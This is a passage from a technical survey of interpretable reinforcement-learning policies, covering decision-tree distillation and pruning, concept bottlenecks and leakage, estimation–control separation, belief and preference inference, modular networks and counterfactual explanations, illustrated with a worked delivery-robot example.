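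Verification can also expose faults that testing misses. In a simplified version of Pong, where a wall replaces the opponent, Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree that played perfectly in 50 test games. Using a verification program, they then found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and miss it. They examined the case by hand, found a region of states where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and corrected it by adding one test at the top of the tree. They then used the program to prove that the repaired tree never loses. The original network did not have this fault, but they could not tell whether it had others. The proof applies only to the tree, so it guarantees how the system will play only if the tree is used in place of the network.

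Verification time is a reasonable proxy for how easily a machine can handle a whole policy, but a weaker guide to how easily a person can. Few people could hold a tree of 769 nodes in mind. The INTERPRETER paper raises this objection to VIPER, calling its deep trees explainable but not interpretable because people cannot carry out the computations themselves.

### Pruned trees and scheduling programs

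Researchers have recently tried to make policies short enough for people to read. Ringer and Tokic begin with distilled trees of up to 1,024 leaves and prune them one edit at a time. After each edit they rerun the policy and keep the change only if it passes a non-inferiority test, which requires the average reward to fall by no more than a set tolerance from the previous version and to stay above a fixed floor. They record every accepted edit, so a reader can see what each one removed and how it affected the reward.

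One way to choose edits to the tree is to cut it at a maximum depth. Another is to remove splits where nearly all the training examples call for the same action. A third, which did best of the three in most tasks, counts how often the running policy visits each node and tries to remove the least visited. If removing a batch of nodes fails the test, the method splits the batch in half and tries again. In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, one such step reduced a tree from eight leaves to six without loss of performance.

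The results for the continuous version of LunarLander are less consistent. The full tree of 1,024 leaves averaged 236.5, a version with 121 leaves averaged 136.8, and one with 32 leaves averaged 206.4. The spread around these averages was between about 90 and 160 points, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The non-inferiority test compares averages without accounting for this spread. It also checks each version mainly against its predecessor, so small losses can accumulate until they reach the floor. And because the test uses measured reward, it cannot prevent the removal of a branch for a rare emergency if no emergency occurs during the test runs. The record of edits offers some protection, since a person could notice the deletion and reverse it.

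*Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) presents ProRL, a system that searches directly for short programs to schedule factory jobs on machines, without distillation. At each step, the program selects one of five standard dispatching rules, such as "most work remaining" or "shortest processing time". Its conditions are weighted sums of five named concepts, including the share of machines that are available. An outer search changes the program's structure, and an inner search adjusts the weights. The programs have a maximum depth of four because people find large ones hard to understand.

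On the largest benchmark problems, with 100 jobs and 20 machines, ProRL's schedules were on average 1.02% longer than the best known, compared with 7.06% for a neural network that chose among the same five rules and 3.90% for a conventional solver given an hour per problem. On problems with 15 jobs and 15 machines, the figure was 9.14% for ProRL, 0.02% for the solver and 6.50% for one neural method that builds whole schedules. The fairest comparison is with the network that had the same rules to choose from, and ProRL's readable policy did better than that network on every set of problems. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to the reward, which arrives only when the schedule is complete and gives the network little to learn from at each step.

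One of the printed programs has just two conditions, so it is easy to simulate. If all five concepts have the value 0.5, the first weighted sum is 0.235, which is positive, so the program selects "most work remaining". If the concept called "shortest operation remaining time balance" rises to 0.7 with the others unchanged, the first sum falls to −0.133, the second is 0.307, and the program switches to "least operations remaining". A reader can check this with a calculator, but it is much harder to say what that balance measures or why its weight in the first sum should be −1.84. Computing the concepts by hand would also mean going through as many as 2,000 operations before running the program.

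### Readable structure and unreadable variables

If an engineer replaced the words in the robot's tree with codes, so that the tests became "is x₁ equal to 0?", "is x₂ equal to 0?" and "is x₃ equal to 1?", a person could still compute every action in at most three steps and see the whole tree at a glance. Inference time and policy size would hardly change, but nobody could tell from the tree that the robot responds to a sensor and a battery. The objection is that such a policy has a readable form without being transparent.

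*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* treats Lipton's levels as nested, so a decision tree with unreadable coded inputs would not count as simulatable. This keeps the definition strict but ignores the fact that the tree is easier to check than a network with coded inputs. It is better to score the structure and the variables separately. The tree then scores well on structure and badly on variables, while a large network whose inputs are named objects does the reverse. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured the two separately by asking people to work out a formula's output and, in a different task, how the formula behaves when one variable changes.

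Scoring structure and variables separately also helps identify which needs repair. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) uses trees to assign unemployed people in Switzerland to training programmes. Bearth and colleagues first transform the data to remove any statistical link with sensitive attributes such as gender, so that the assignments don't depend on them. The resulting tree is as short as before, but its tests apply to adjusted quantities that have no everyday meaning. They therefore add a step that translates the tree back into the original features while keeping the fairness adjustment. The tree's structure was already readable, and this step makes its variables readable too.

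Named variables are especially useful when someone has to correct a policy. One of INTERPRETER's programs for Pong used the opponent's vertical position instead of the ball's in one of its six tests. The fault had no effect in training, because the two positions were 99.9% correlated, but the program failed in a version of the game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Kohler and colleagues replaced the opponent's position with the ball's in that test. The program then played as well as before in the original game and no longer failed in the altered one. In Seaquest, adding one line that sends the submarine up when it has found a diver raised the share of cases in which it rescued at least one diver from 18.6% to 98.5%. If the variables had been named only x₁₇ and x₄₂, a person could still have simulated both programs perfectly but would have had no reason to make either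 change.

Naming the variables does not guarantee that the list is complete. Kohler and colleagues point out that if the description of Seaquest omits the submarine's oxygen level, the policy cannot learn to use it, and the same limit applies to any concept bottleneck. Even if every test in such a policy were short, correctly labelled and easy to follow, the submarine would still run out of oxygen.

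## Separation: examining the parts one at a time

When the Seaquest submarine runs out of oxygen, the program may have no variable for oxygen, may have one that holds the wrong level, or may have the right level but respond badly. If the policy meets the separation requirement, an engineer can check each possibility on its own by giving one part an input or altering it, holding the other parts fixed, and observing the result.

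Researchers divide policies into parts in four main ways. The table shows how each would work for the delivery robot. In the last row, a neural network replaces the robot's rule.

| Division | Parts | What connects them | Test of one part alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and choice | The sensor; the six-line rule | The word "clear" or "blocked" | Give the rule a chosen word, whatever is in the corridor |
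| Estimation and control | Bayes' rule; a rule that picks an action for each belief | The belief, such as 0.66 | Give the choice rule a chosen belief |
| Beliefs and preferences | The probabilities; the scores | The expected score of each action | Change one score and keep every probability |
| Modules in a network | Groups of neurons | The weights between groups | Disable one group and leave the rest running |

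### Perception and choice

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built policies for Atari games that contain one concept bottleneck after another. Their successive concept bottleneck agents, or SCoBots, choose an action in three stages:

1. *Object extraction* turns the last few frames into a list of objects, each with properties such as type, position, size and colour.
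2. *Relation extraction* applies fixed functions to that list to compute quantities such as speed or the vertical distance between two objects.
3. *Action selection* picks an action from those quantities. The team first trains a small neural network for this stage and then distils it into a decision tree with VIPER.

A person can trace a decision back through the stages. In Skiing, the tree steers right in one situation because the signed horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. SCoBots scored at least as well as ordinary deep networks on all nine games in the study.

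In Pong, the tree exposed the fault that Kohler and colleagues repaired in their own program. It chose moves mainly from the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. Delfosse and colleagues traced this to the game's opponent, which is programmed to follow the ball with a short delay. To confirm the diagnosis, they made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. Scores fell to the level of random play, both for SCoBots and for deep networks trained on the screen image. Importance maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output, had not revealed the problem because they marked the player, the ball and the opponent alike. The bottlenecks made the fault visible and easy to repair, though they did not prevent it. Once the team removed the opponent from the list of objects, SCoBots learned to play both versions of the game.

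A fault in Kangaroo needed a different repair. The player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. The objects and relations were adequate but the reward was wrong, so the team added a reward based on the distance to the joey. The agent then completed the level.

These experiments tested the later stages with nearly perfect perception, because the object list came from the game's memory. In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) used a learned object detector instead. In Boxing, the best rule-based agent that used detected objects scored 51.8, while the same configuration scored 91.2 with true objects. Before distillation into rules, the corresponding networks had scored 65.0 with detected objects and 93.0 with true ones. Distillation lowered the score by about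 13 points with detected objects but only about 2 with true ones, which suggests that errors in one stage can add to those in the next. Each average comes from only five episodes, and the researchers appear to have trained a new action selector for each kind of input. A stricter test would keep one selector and change only the objects it receives.

### Which concepts to include

*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) presents a method for choosing a policy's concepts from a long list of candidates. Each concept is a yes-or-no question about the state, such as whether the paddle is above the middle of the screen. The policy chooses actions using only the answers to the selected questions, so it has to treat two states alike if their answers are all the same. This does harm if the states call for different actions.

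The method measures the difference between two states by their action values. The Q-distance is the largest difference for any action:

D(s, s′) = max |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|, over all actions a.

The abstraction error of a set of concepts, ε, is the largest Q-distance between any two states that the concepts fail to distinguish. If V* is the value of the best policy overall and V_c that of the best policy using only those concepts, then

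V*(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2ε ÷ (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor.

Suppose an engineer removes the battery level from the robot's concepts. The long route is worth 4 with a high battery and −9 with a low one, so the abstraction error ε is 13. The difference is the same after a "clear" reading as after a "blocked" one, even though after "clear" the robot should take the short route whatever the battery level. The abstraction error can therefore include differences that do not affect the choice, so Raman and colleagues' algorithm must also distinguish a set share of the pairs of states with different best actions (75% in their main experiments).

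The bound is loose: with a discount factor of 0.99, it allows a loss of 20,000 times ε, so it guarantees little unless ε is almost zero. It can justify preferring one set of concepts to another, but it doesn't predict performance. A more practical guarantee covers errors in the action values. If no value is wrong by more than δ, the selected set's abstraction error is at most 4δ above the smallest possible. No comparable guarantee covers errors in detecting the concepts. Raman and colleagues prove that if an adversary can choose where the detectors err, even near-perfect detectors can make the two most different states look the same.

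In the experiments, the algorithm could keep a quarter of the candidate concepts. With perfect detectors, it beat three simpler selection methods in four of five tasks, by 5% in Boxing and up to 159% in CartPole, but did poorly in Pong. Good selection could not make up for poor detection. In CartPole, the score reached only 43 out of 100 with detectors that were 85% accurate, compared with 77 using three concepts detected with 95% accuracy.

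The team also corrected a random half of the concept values while the policies ran. This changes the concept values the choice rule receives but not the rule itself, so it tests perception and choice separately. Policies with concepts from the new algorithm again did best, by 87% in MiniGrid, a simulated grid of rooms, but by only 0.5% in Boxing. The accompanying theorem adds little because its assumptions are close to its conclusion. It assumes that a lower ε means a better policy when detection is perfect, and that this ranking holds when detection gets worse.

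Although these policies separate perception from choice, they are not transparent. The choice rule for Pong is a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units, and nobody could work out its actions by hand.

### Leakage

Correcting a concept works as a test only if the variable holds what its name describes and nothing more. Suppose a camera and a neural network replace the robot's sensor, and the network produces a number between 0 and 1 for "blocked". Training might lead it to produce 0.9 for a stack of boxes and 0.7 for a person who will soon walk on. Both values count as "blocked", so the concept is perfectly accurate. But the choice rule can use the difference, sending the robot the long way around boxes and making it take another reading for a person. A variable that carries information its name does not cover is said to have leakage.

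*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that leakage makes a model harder to interpret and corrections less reliable. An engineer who changes 0.7 to 1 just to confirm that the corridor is blocked may also remove the sign that a person is there. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is difficult to notice because it does not directly impair performance. The paper describes a classifier that stores the name of a basketball team in the variable "young" because the team helps it predict "male".

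*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal definition of *task leakage*. It uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If C is the true concept, Ĉ the model's version and Y the answer, task leakage occurs when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y).

The model's version of a concept contains more information about the answer than the true concept does. *Inter-concept leakage* is the corresponding excess between concepts, which *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures as how much more information two predicted concepts contain about each other than their true values do.

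Several tests can reveal leakage:

- *Compare true and learned concepts.* *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* trains one simple classifier on the true values and another on the learned ones, starting with the concepts least correlated with the answer and adding the rest in order. Learned concepts leak if they ever give better predictions.
- *Shuffle the labels.* *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains each model after reassigning the concept labels among the images at random. The labels then hold no information about the image or the answer, so a model that still predicts well must be getting its information some other way.
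- *Substitute the true values.* The same paper puts true concept values into a model trained on the correct labels. If accuracy drops, the model was relying on something other than the concepts. One older design leaked strongly, because its final stage used continuous activations.

A model can have a low leakage score even if its bottleneck does not work. In *Measuring What Matters*, a standard concept bottleneck had a task leakage score of 0.0523, while another model scored only 0.0017 because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. An engineer therefore also needs to check that changing the concepts changes the output.

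All these tests come from image classification. To apply them to a policy, an engineer would replace the classifier's answer with the policy's action. A recurrent policy would also need a check on its memory, which can carry information from one step to the next without passing it through the concepts.

The Pong fault could pass every one of these tests, because the variable for the opponent's position held exactly what its name said.

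One remedy for leakage is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the choice rule. The boxes and the person would then both give 1. But rounding also discards genuine uncertainty, and the robot's best policy depends on the difference between a belief of 0.66 and one of 0.90.

### Estimation and control

Control engineering has an exact result about when an engineer can separate working out the state from deciding what to do. The separation principle of linear-quadratic control applies when the next state and the measurements are linear functions of the present state and action plus random noise, and the cost is quadratic. In the standard version the noise is also Gaussian. The best action is then

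u = −K x̂,

where x̂ is the expected state given all measurements so far and K is a gain that does not depend on the noise. A procedure called the Kalman filter computes x̂, and its design does not depend on the costs. An engineer can therefore design the filter and the gain independently, and together they form the best possible policy.

Suppose the delivery robot has to keep to the middle of a corridor. Its next offset from the middle is its current offset plus its steering correction plus a random push with variance 1. The penalty for each step is the squared offset plus the squared correction. To minimize the average penalty over a long run, the robot should correct 62% of its estimated offset at every step. If the error variance of its position sensor rises from 1 to 4, the filter should give each new measurement a weight of 0.39 instead of 0.62, but the robot should still correct 62%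 of the estimate. If the penalty on corrections becomes four times as large instead, the robot should correct only 39%, and the filter stays the same. The engineer can test the filter by measuring its estimation errors and the steering by supplying the true offset.

The principle can fail if the dynamics are nonlinear, if the cost is not quadratic, or if an action affects how much the agent will learn. Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1968 that it can fail even with linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, if two controllers act in turn and the second has no access to the first's observations.

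The principle does not cover the robot's choice of route, because a second reading serves only to provide information. A weaker separation still holds because the best policy needs only the belief. It always divides into an estimator that computes the belief and a choice rule that maps the belief to an action. However, the robot cannot simply treat the most probable state as certain. After one "blocked" reading with a low battery, the probability that the corridor is blocked is 0.66. If the blockage were certain, the long route would be better, at −9 against −10 for the short route. At a belief of 0.66, though, the short route is worth −3.17, so treating the blockage as certain would lower the expected value by 5.83.

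The final choice between routes uses a threshold of 0.3 when the battery is high and 0.95 when it is low. An engineer can test the low-battery threshold by setting the belief to 0.94 and then to 0.96. Watching deliveries would not test it, because the robot takes only one reading when its battery is low, which leaves its belief at 0.66 or lower. If someone had entered 0.75 by mistake, the robot would behave the same way on every delivery. To test the estimator, the engineer can check whether, over many deliveries with a single "blocked" reading, the corridor is blocked about 66% of the time.

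The two parts are not fully independent, because the robot can choose to take a second reading. Suppose that reading came from a poorer sensor, which reads "blocked" with probability 0.8 if the corridor is blocked and 0.3 if it is clear. After one "blocked" reading from the original sensor, even a "clear" from the poorer one would leave the belief at 0.36. That is still above the high-battery threshold of 0.3, so with a high battery the robot should take the long route without a second reading. The engineer could keep both route thresholds but would have to recalculate when a second reading is worth taking.

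All of this assumes that the engineer knows the probabilities. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) treats learning unknown dynamics as a separate problem from control and state estimation.

### Beliefs and preferences

The robot's route thresholds follow from the scores, which represent its preferences. An observer who sees only the robot's behaviour has to infer both the scores and its beliefs. Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023) attempted part of this in *Explaining by Imitating* with INTERPOLE, which uses records of actions and test results to reconstruct how doctors make decisions.

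INTERPOLE fits two components together. The *decision dynamics* describe how the doctor updates beliefs, using probabilities that may be wrong about the world. The *decision boundaries* divide the range of possible beliefs into regions where different actions are most likely. Each action a has a central point μ_a in that range, and its probability at belief b is proportional to

exp(−η ‖b − μ_a‖²),

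where ‖b − μ_a‖ is the distance between the belief and the central point, and η controls how abruptly behaviour changes at a boundary. For the robot with a high battery, central points at 0.1 for the short route and 0.5 for the long one would put the boundary at 0.3.

Hüyük and colleagues applied INTERPOLE to the records of 1,737 patients in an Alzheimer's study, where the decision at each six-monthly visit was whether to order an MRI scan. In 6.5% of patients, a late scan led immediately to near-certainty that the patient had deteriorated, which suggests that an earlier scan could have brought the diagnosis forward. All nine clinicians the team consulted preferred the reconstructed sequence of beliefs to the raw record, and seven preferred decision boundaries to a reward function as a description of the policy.

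A simulation showed why the two components have to be fitted jointly. The simulated doctor had a mistaken belief about how often a test misses disease, and declared a patient healthy once it was about 90% confident. INTERPOLE recovered the 90% threshold. Another method, which first estimated the test's true accuracy, reproduced much the same behaviour but put the threshold at about 70%. A doctor who trusts the test too much and requires 90% confidence can therefore act like one who judges the test correctly and requires only 70%.

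INTERPOLE is an early method for separating beliefs from preferences. The separation is incomplete because a decision boundary shows where the doctor's choice changes, but not which outcomes the doctor was weighing. Hüyük and colleagues say that the method does not identify anyone's real intentions.

Preferences are hard to recover because different preferences can produce the same behaviour. Changing the robot's score for the long route with a low battery from −9 to −20 leaves its policy the same, because the short route was already better in every low-battery situation the robot encounters. Any score below about −7.2 gives the same six-line rule. Doubling every score, including the penalty for a second reading, doesn't change the policy either.

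If the choice rule is a separate part, an engineer can still tell whether it scores the long route at −9 or −20 by giving it a belief of 0.97. The short route is then worth −9.4, so a robot with the −9 score takes the long route and one with the −20 score takes the short route. Without access to the choice rule, the engineer could move both robots to a building where the corridor is blocked 90% of the time and give them that figure. One "blocked" reading would then raise their beliefs to 0.98, and with low batteries they would take different routes. This agrees with *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which makes the point that an observer can fully determine an agent's rewards only from its best policies in several environments.

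Behaviour can leave beliefs undetermined too. With the scores and sensor unchanged, the robot's six-line rule is the best policy for any prior probability of a blocked corridor between about 0.03 and 0.33. Yet Richens and colleagues proved that the policy of a sufficiently general agent determines an approximate model of its environment. The theorem has three conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities do not change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
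- The agent observes the whole state and chooses actions deterministically.
- The agent can pursue many goals, including sequences of up to n sub-goals and choices between such sequences. Its probability of achieving each is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate extracted from the policy, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

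In the proof, each probability is inferred from how the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Suppose a more general delivery robot can pursue any such goal, and each attempt to drive through the corridor succeeds with probability 0.7. Its task is either to turn left first and then succeed on at most k of 100 attempts, or to turn right first and then succeed on more than k. A competent robot turns right when k is 50 and left when k is 90. It switches when k is near 70, so an observer can infer that the probability is about 0.7 without looking inside the robot.

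For a probability of 0.7 and perfect performance on sequences of up to 101 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.065. If the agent achieves goals only half as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.092. For a rare event with a probability of 0.01, even perfect performance allows an error of 0.014, which is larger than the probability. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. In experiments on a random environment with 20 states, their procedure recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

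The theorem is consistent with the example of the six-line rule, because the delivery robot has only one goal. It does not separate beliefs from preferences by behaviour alone, since the person extracting the model supplies the goals. It also locates the model in the policy as a whole, so there may be no distinct part for an engineer to inspect. Richens and colleagues note that the agent need not use the model to plan.

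*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of the state and to agents that choose actions at random. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires δ to be below one half and guarantees lower accuracy.

The converse of the theorem does not hold, because an agent can have accurate knowledge and still choose badly. In *Interpretable by Design*, Zakershahrak (2025) built networks with separate modules for choosing actions and for answering questions about a grid world, such as which squares the agent could reach. A network trained only to answer questions scored 0.99 out of 1 for identifying reachable squares, but its average return was 0.31. This low return is not very surprising, since the network had no training from rewards. A network trained only to act scored 0.72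 on the same questions and had an average return of 0.89. Training on both tasks gave a score of 0.97 and an average return of 0.82.

### Modules inside a network

An engineer can also train an ordinary network in a way that favours separate parts. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) assign each neuron a position and penalise connections according to their weight and length. The penalty is logarithmic, so it is lower for a few strong connections than for many weak ones. Leaving length aside, the penalty is log 3, or 1.10, for one connection of weight 2, and 2 log 2, or 1.39, for two of weight 1. Periodically, the program swaps neurons within a layer if that lowers the total penalty. Later it deletes the weakest connections and trains the network further without the penalty.

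Soligo and colleagues find modules by adapting the Louvain algorithm, which groups a network's nodes so that connections within groups are stronger than expected by chance. They then merge neighbouring groups as long as this improves the sum of two scores, *isolation* and *correlation alignment*. Isolation is the share of a module's connection weight that stays inside it. Correlation alignment measures how well groups based on connections match groups based on which neurons are active together. The second score matters because neurons can be strongly connected without serving the same function.

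The team tested this on three small grid tasks, in which an agent had to reach a key or avoid moving obstacles. Separate modules emerged for movement along different axes. To check what a module did, they effectively disabled it by setting all its parameters to −50 and left the other modules unchanged. In one network, disabling a module reduced up and down moves by 95%. The division was less clean in a network with a weaker penalty, where disabling one module cut up and down moves by 91% but disabling the other cut left and right moves by only 42%.

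The researchers also reversed the sign of every parameter in a module. In the key task, the agent's up and down moves led to 37 successes for every failure when the module was intact. Disabling the module lowered this to 9 successes for every failure, and reversing its signs led to 103 failures for every success. Disabling a module mostly removes a kind of action, while reversing its signs makes the agent perform that action wrongly.

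Modularity reduced the average return by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks, but by only 0.8% in the key task. The method also does not always divide the network. In Pong it produced a single module, although the network had become sparse enough to show the same dependence on the opponent's position that Delfosse and colleagues had found.

Modular policies do not necessarily have simpler explanations. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) fitted a decision tree to each neuron's activity and used the paths through the trees as candidate behaviours. Their modularity score is high when each neuron carries information about only one behaviour. In simple control tasks, this score had almost no correlation with how short the explanations were. A related score, which measures whether one neuron stands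 out as the best indicator of each behaviour, correlated with shorter and simpler explanations at 0.43 to 0.51.

Some networks develop a recognisable function without any special penalty. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found planning inside an agent trained on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent was model-free, meaning that its designers gave it no model of how the puzzle changes. The team first trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a concept from a network's internal activity, to detect concepts relevant to planning. They then examined how plans formed inside the network and found that altering those plans changed the agent's behaviour. The ability to plan appeared at the same stage of training as the ability to benefit from extra computation before acting. The planning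 process resembled a parallel form of bidirectional search, which works forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two meet. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) also describes planning in a recurrent network for Sokoban.

Bush and colleagues had to alter the plans because a probe is itself trained. As Richens and colleagues point out, when a probe succeeds, it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent or in the probe. An engineer knows where a SCoBot calculates the distance between two paddles because someone specified the function, but Bush and colleagues had to find the plan and then show that the agent's moves depended on it.

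## Counterfactual reasoning: answering "what if" about states, actions and outcomes

Researchers use "counterfactual reasoning" to mean two things. An agent may work out where its moves would lead before it makes one, as Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent does. A person may also ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, for example by pushing a particular box to the left. A policy can allow one without the other. The delivery robot's six-line rule only supplies an action for each situation, so it compares no alternatives before the robot acts. But anyone who has the rule, the probabilities and the scores can work out what the robot would have done with a high battery, or how the long route would have turned out. A network may compare many alternatives internally, but in a form that nobody can read.

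Interpretability depends on whether people can get answers to "what if" questions about a policy's states, actions and outcomes. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) distinguishes between work that uses counterfactuals to learn better policies from limited data and work that uses them to explain decisions.

The tools needed to answer a "what if" question depend on what is being changed. Running a policy on a different state is enough to show how it would act there. Predicting the effects of a different action also requires a model or simulator of the environment. Working out how a particular past episode would have ended after such a change requires a structural causal model that also covers chance events.

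### A different state

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, explain a single action by searching for similar states in which the policy would act differently. They describe each state by a list of factors, some numerical (such as a position) and some categorical (such as a colour). The distance between two states is

d(s, s′) = Σ |xⱼ − xⱼ′| over the numerical factors + the number of categorical factors that differ.

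A *minimal counterfactual state* for s is one of the states closest to s in which the policy chooses a different action. The *robustness region* of s contains every state reachable from s through changes of size 1 without the policy's action changing along the way. To find both, the program starts at s and runs the policy on each neighbouring state. If the action is the same, it adds that state to the region and continues from there. If the action differs, it records the state as part of the boundary. The method queries the policy itself, so it needs no access to the policy's internals, and its results can't differ from the policy's actions as a distilled tree's can.

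The robot's rule depends on three factors (latest reading, battery, and whether it has already taken a second reading), each with two values, so there are eight states. After a first "blocked" reading with a low battery, the robot goes short. It does the same in five other states, and all six are connected, so they form the robustness region. The only minimal counterfactual state is the one with a high battery, where the robot reads again. If the robot starts from that high-battery state, the region contains only that state, because changing any of the three factors changes the action.

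Elashkin and Grumberg's definition accepts any other action, so the counterfactual may not answer the question someone has in mind. For example, a person who wants to know why the robot didn't take the long route on a low battery needs a state two changes away, with a high battery and a second "blocked" reading.

The size of a region is also hard to interpret. Elashkin and Grumberg tested networks at three stages of training on Taxi, a simulated grid where a cab collects and delivers a passenger. In a state where the cab should pick up the passenger, the fully trained network's region held only three states, which differed only in the destination. In a state where the cab should drive south, the region held one state halfway through training, when the network wrongly chose north, and 125 at the end. A small region can therefore reflect either precision or error. In MiniGrid, they treat a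 region of two states as a sign of brittleness, but a good policy could also have a small region just before a turn.

Distances between states depend on how we describe them. Suppose an engineer records the robot's battery as a whole percentage, with anything below 50 counting as low. At 80%, after one "blocked" reading, the nearest low-battery state is now 31 steps away, while a change in the reading is still one step. The policy is the same, but the minimal counterfactuals no longer include a change in the battery, and the region grows from one state to 51.

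### Similar states that are out of reach

In the low-battery explanation, the minimal counterfactual state differs from the actual state in a single factor, but no sequence of actions leads to it because none of the robot's three actions charges its battery.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, object to methods borrowed from single predictions because two states can have similar features and still be many steps apart, and because the rules of an environment may make some features, such as the position of a goal, impossible to change. They argue that the distance between states should account for time, and that advice should consist of actions the environment allows. In the strategy game StarCraft, for example, the answer to "Why didn't the agent attack?" might be that it would first have to build an army.

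Whether reachability matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. An engineer can correctly conclude from "With a high battery, the robot would have read again" that the rule depends on the battery. The statement is useless as advice during the delivery, but it could help whoever charges the robot beforehand.

Gajcin and Dusparic's own method, *RACCER* (2023), looks for counterfactual states by trying out sequences of actions. It scores each candidate on three measures, which Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, describe as follows:

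- *reachability*, the number of actions needed to get there;
- *fidelity*, how likely the policy is to take that path;
- *stochastic uncertainty*, how likely chance is to prevent the actions from leading there.

Suppose the robot has a high battery and one "blocked" reading, and someone asks what would make it go long. The answer is a second "blocked" reading. The state with two "blocked" readings is one action away, and the policy always takes that action, which leads there with probability 0.66. Later variants of the method search either forward from the present or backward, by changing the agent's past actions.

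Gajcin and colleagues compared these searches with a generative network, which produces altered states directly, on a simulated bike-sharing system with five stations and 38 features. All the states found by searching were plausible, compared with 82% of the generated ones. However, a state counted as plausible if it satisfied just three constraints, such as no station holding more bikes than it has room for, and states that come from running the environment would almost always satisfy them. On average, the generated states differed from the original state in 69% of features, and those from the original search method in 31%. The search took 191 seconds per explanation, or 35 in its fastest variant, while the network took less than a millisecond after about 14 hours of training.

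Besides counterfactuals about an agent's state, Gajcin and Dusparic propose counterfactuals about its goals, its preferences between objectives, and unexpected events. A passenger in an automated taxi may find a detour easier to accept after learning that the taxi would have gone straight to the destination if it weren't collecting someone else. A counterfactual about the robot's preferences would be "If the long route on a low battery scored −7 instead of −9, the robot would take a second reading before committing itself."

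Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025), in *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, change the planning problem itself. In one example, a driver has to deliver goods by truck, but the truck is at the depot and the driver is at a coffee shop and cannot get to the depot. No plan exists, so there is no action to explain. Starting the driver at the depot is a minimal change that makes the problem solvable. The paper distinguishes changes that allow at least one plan with a desired property from changes that guarantee that property in every valid plan.

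### A different action, behaviour or policy

To find out what a different action would lead to, someone has to run it forward in a simulator, which produces a simulated trajectory called a rollout. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, built a system of five language-model agents that turns questions in ordinary language into such simulations. They tested it on a policy that controls two pumps to keep the water in two of four connected tanks at target levels. The system handles three types of counterfactual:

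- *Action-based.* The user names an action and a period, for instance setting the first pump to 2.5 volts for 200 seconds. Control then returns to the original policy.
- *Behaviour-based.* The user describes a style, such as "more conservative", and the system adjusts the original sequence of actions to match.
- *Policy-based.* The user describes another rule, such as a controller that switches between only two settings. One language model writes the program, and others check it and help to correct it.

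For behaviour-based questions, the system converts the description into a number α and calculates

new aₜ = new aₜ₋₁ + α × (original aₜ − new aₜ₋₁).

If the original policy raises a pump from 2 volts to 4 and keeps it there, a conservative α of 0.3 gives 2.6 volts, then 3.02, and continues towards 4. An aggressive α of 1.5 overshoots to 5 volts and then drops to 3.5.

The system plots the rollout beside the original trajectory. In one case, the water level in a tank had first moved away from its new target, which looked like a mistake. When Kim and colleagues asked for the opposite behaviour, that level no longer moved the wrong way, but the level in the other tank did so more strongly, and control became worse overall. The comparison shows that the original movement avoided a larger one in the other tank, because each pump affects both tanks.

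The system, using GPT-4.1 with a few worked examples in its instructions, assigned 97.5% of test questions to the right type of explanation. That figure measures whether it interpreted questions correctly, not whether the simulated answers would hold for real tanks. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator may not be available in practice.

Someone might ask how the robot would score under a different policy that took the long route whenever its first reading was "blocked". With a high battery, its average score would fall slightly, from 7.03 to 6.94. With a low battery, it would fall from 4.00 to 1.61. In Pearl's terms, these averages are answers about interventions, and they don't describe any particular delivery.

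### The smallest change that reaches a target

Instead of proposing an alternative policy, a person can name a result and ask what change would produce it. Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, present COUNTERPOL, which looks for the smallest change to a policy that would give it a chosen average return. It minimises

|J(π) − R| + k × KL(π₀ ‖ π),

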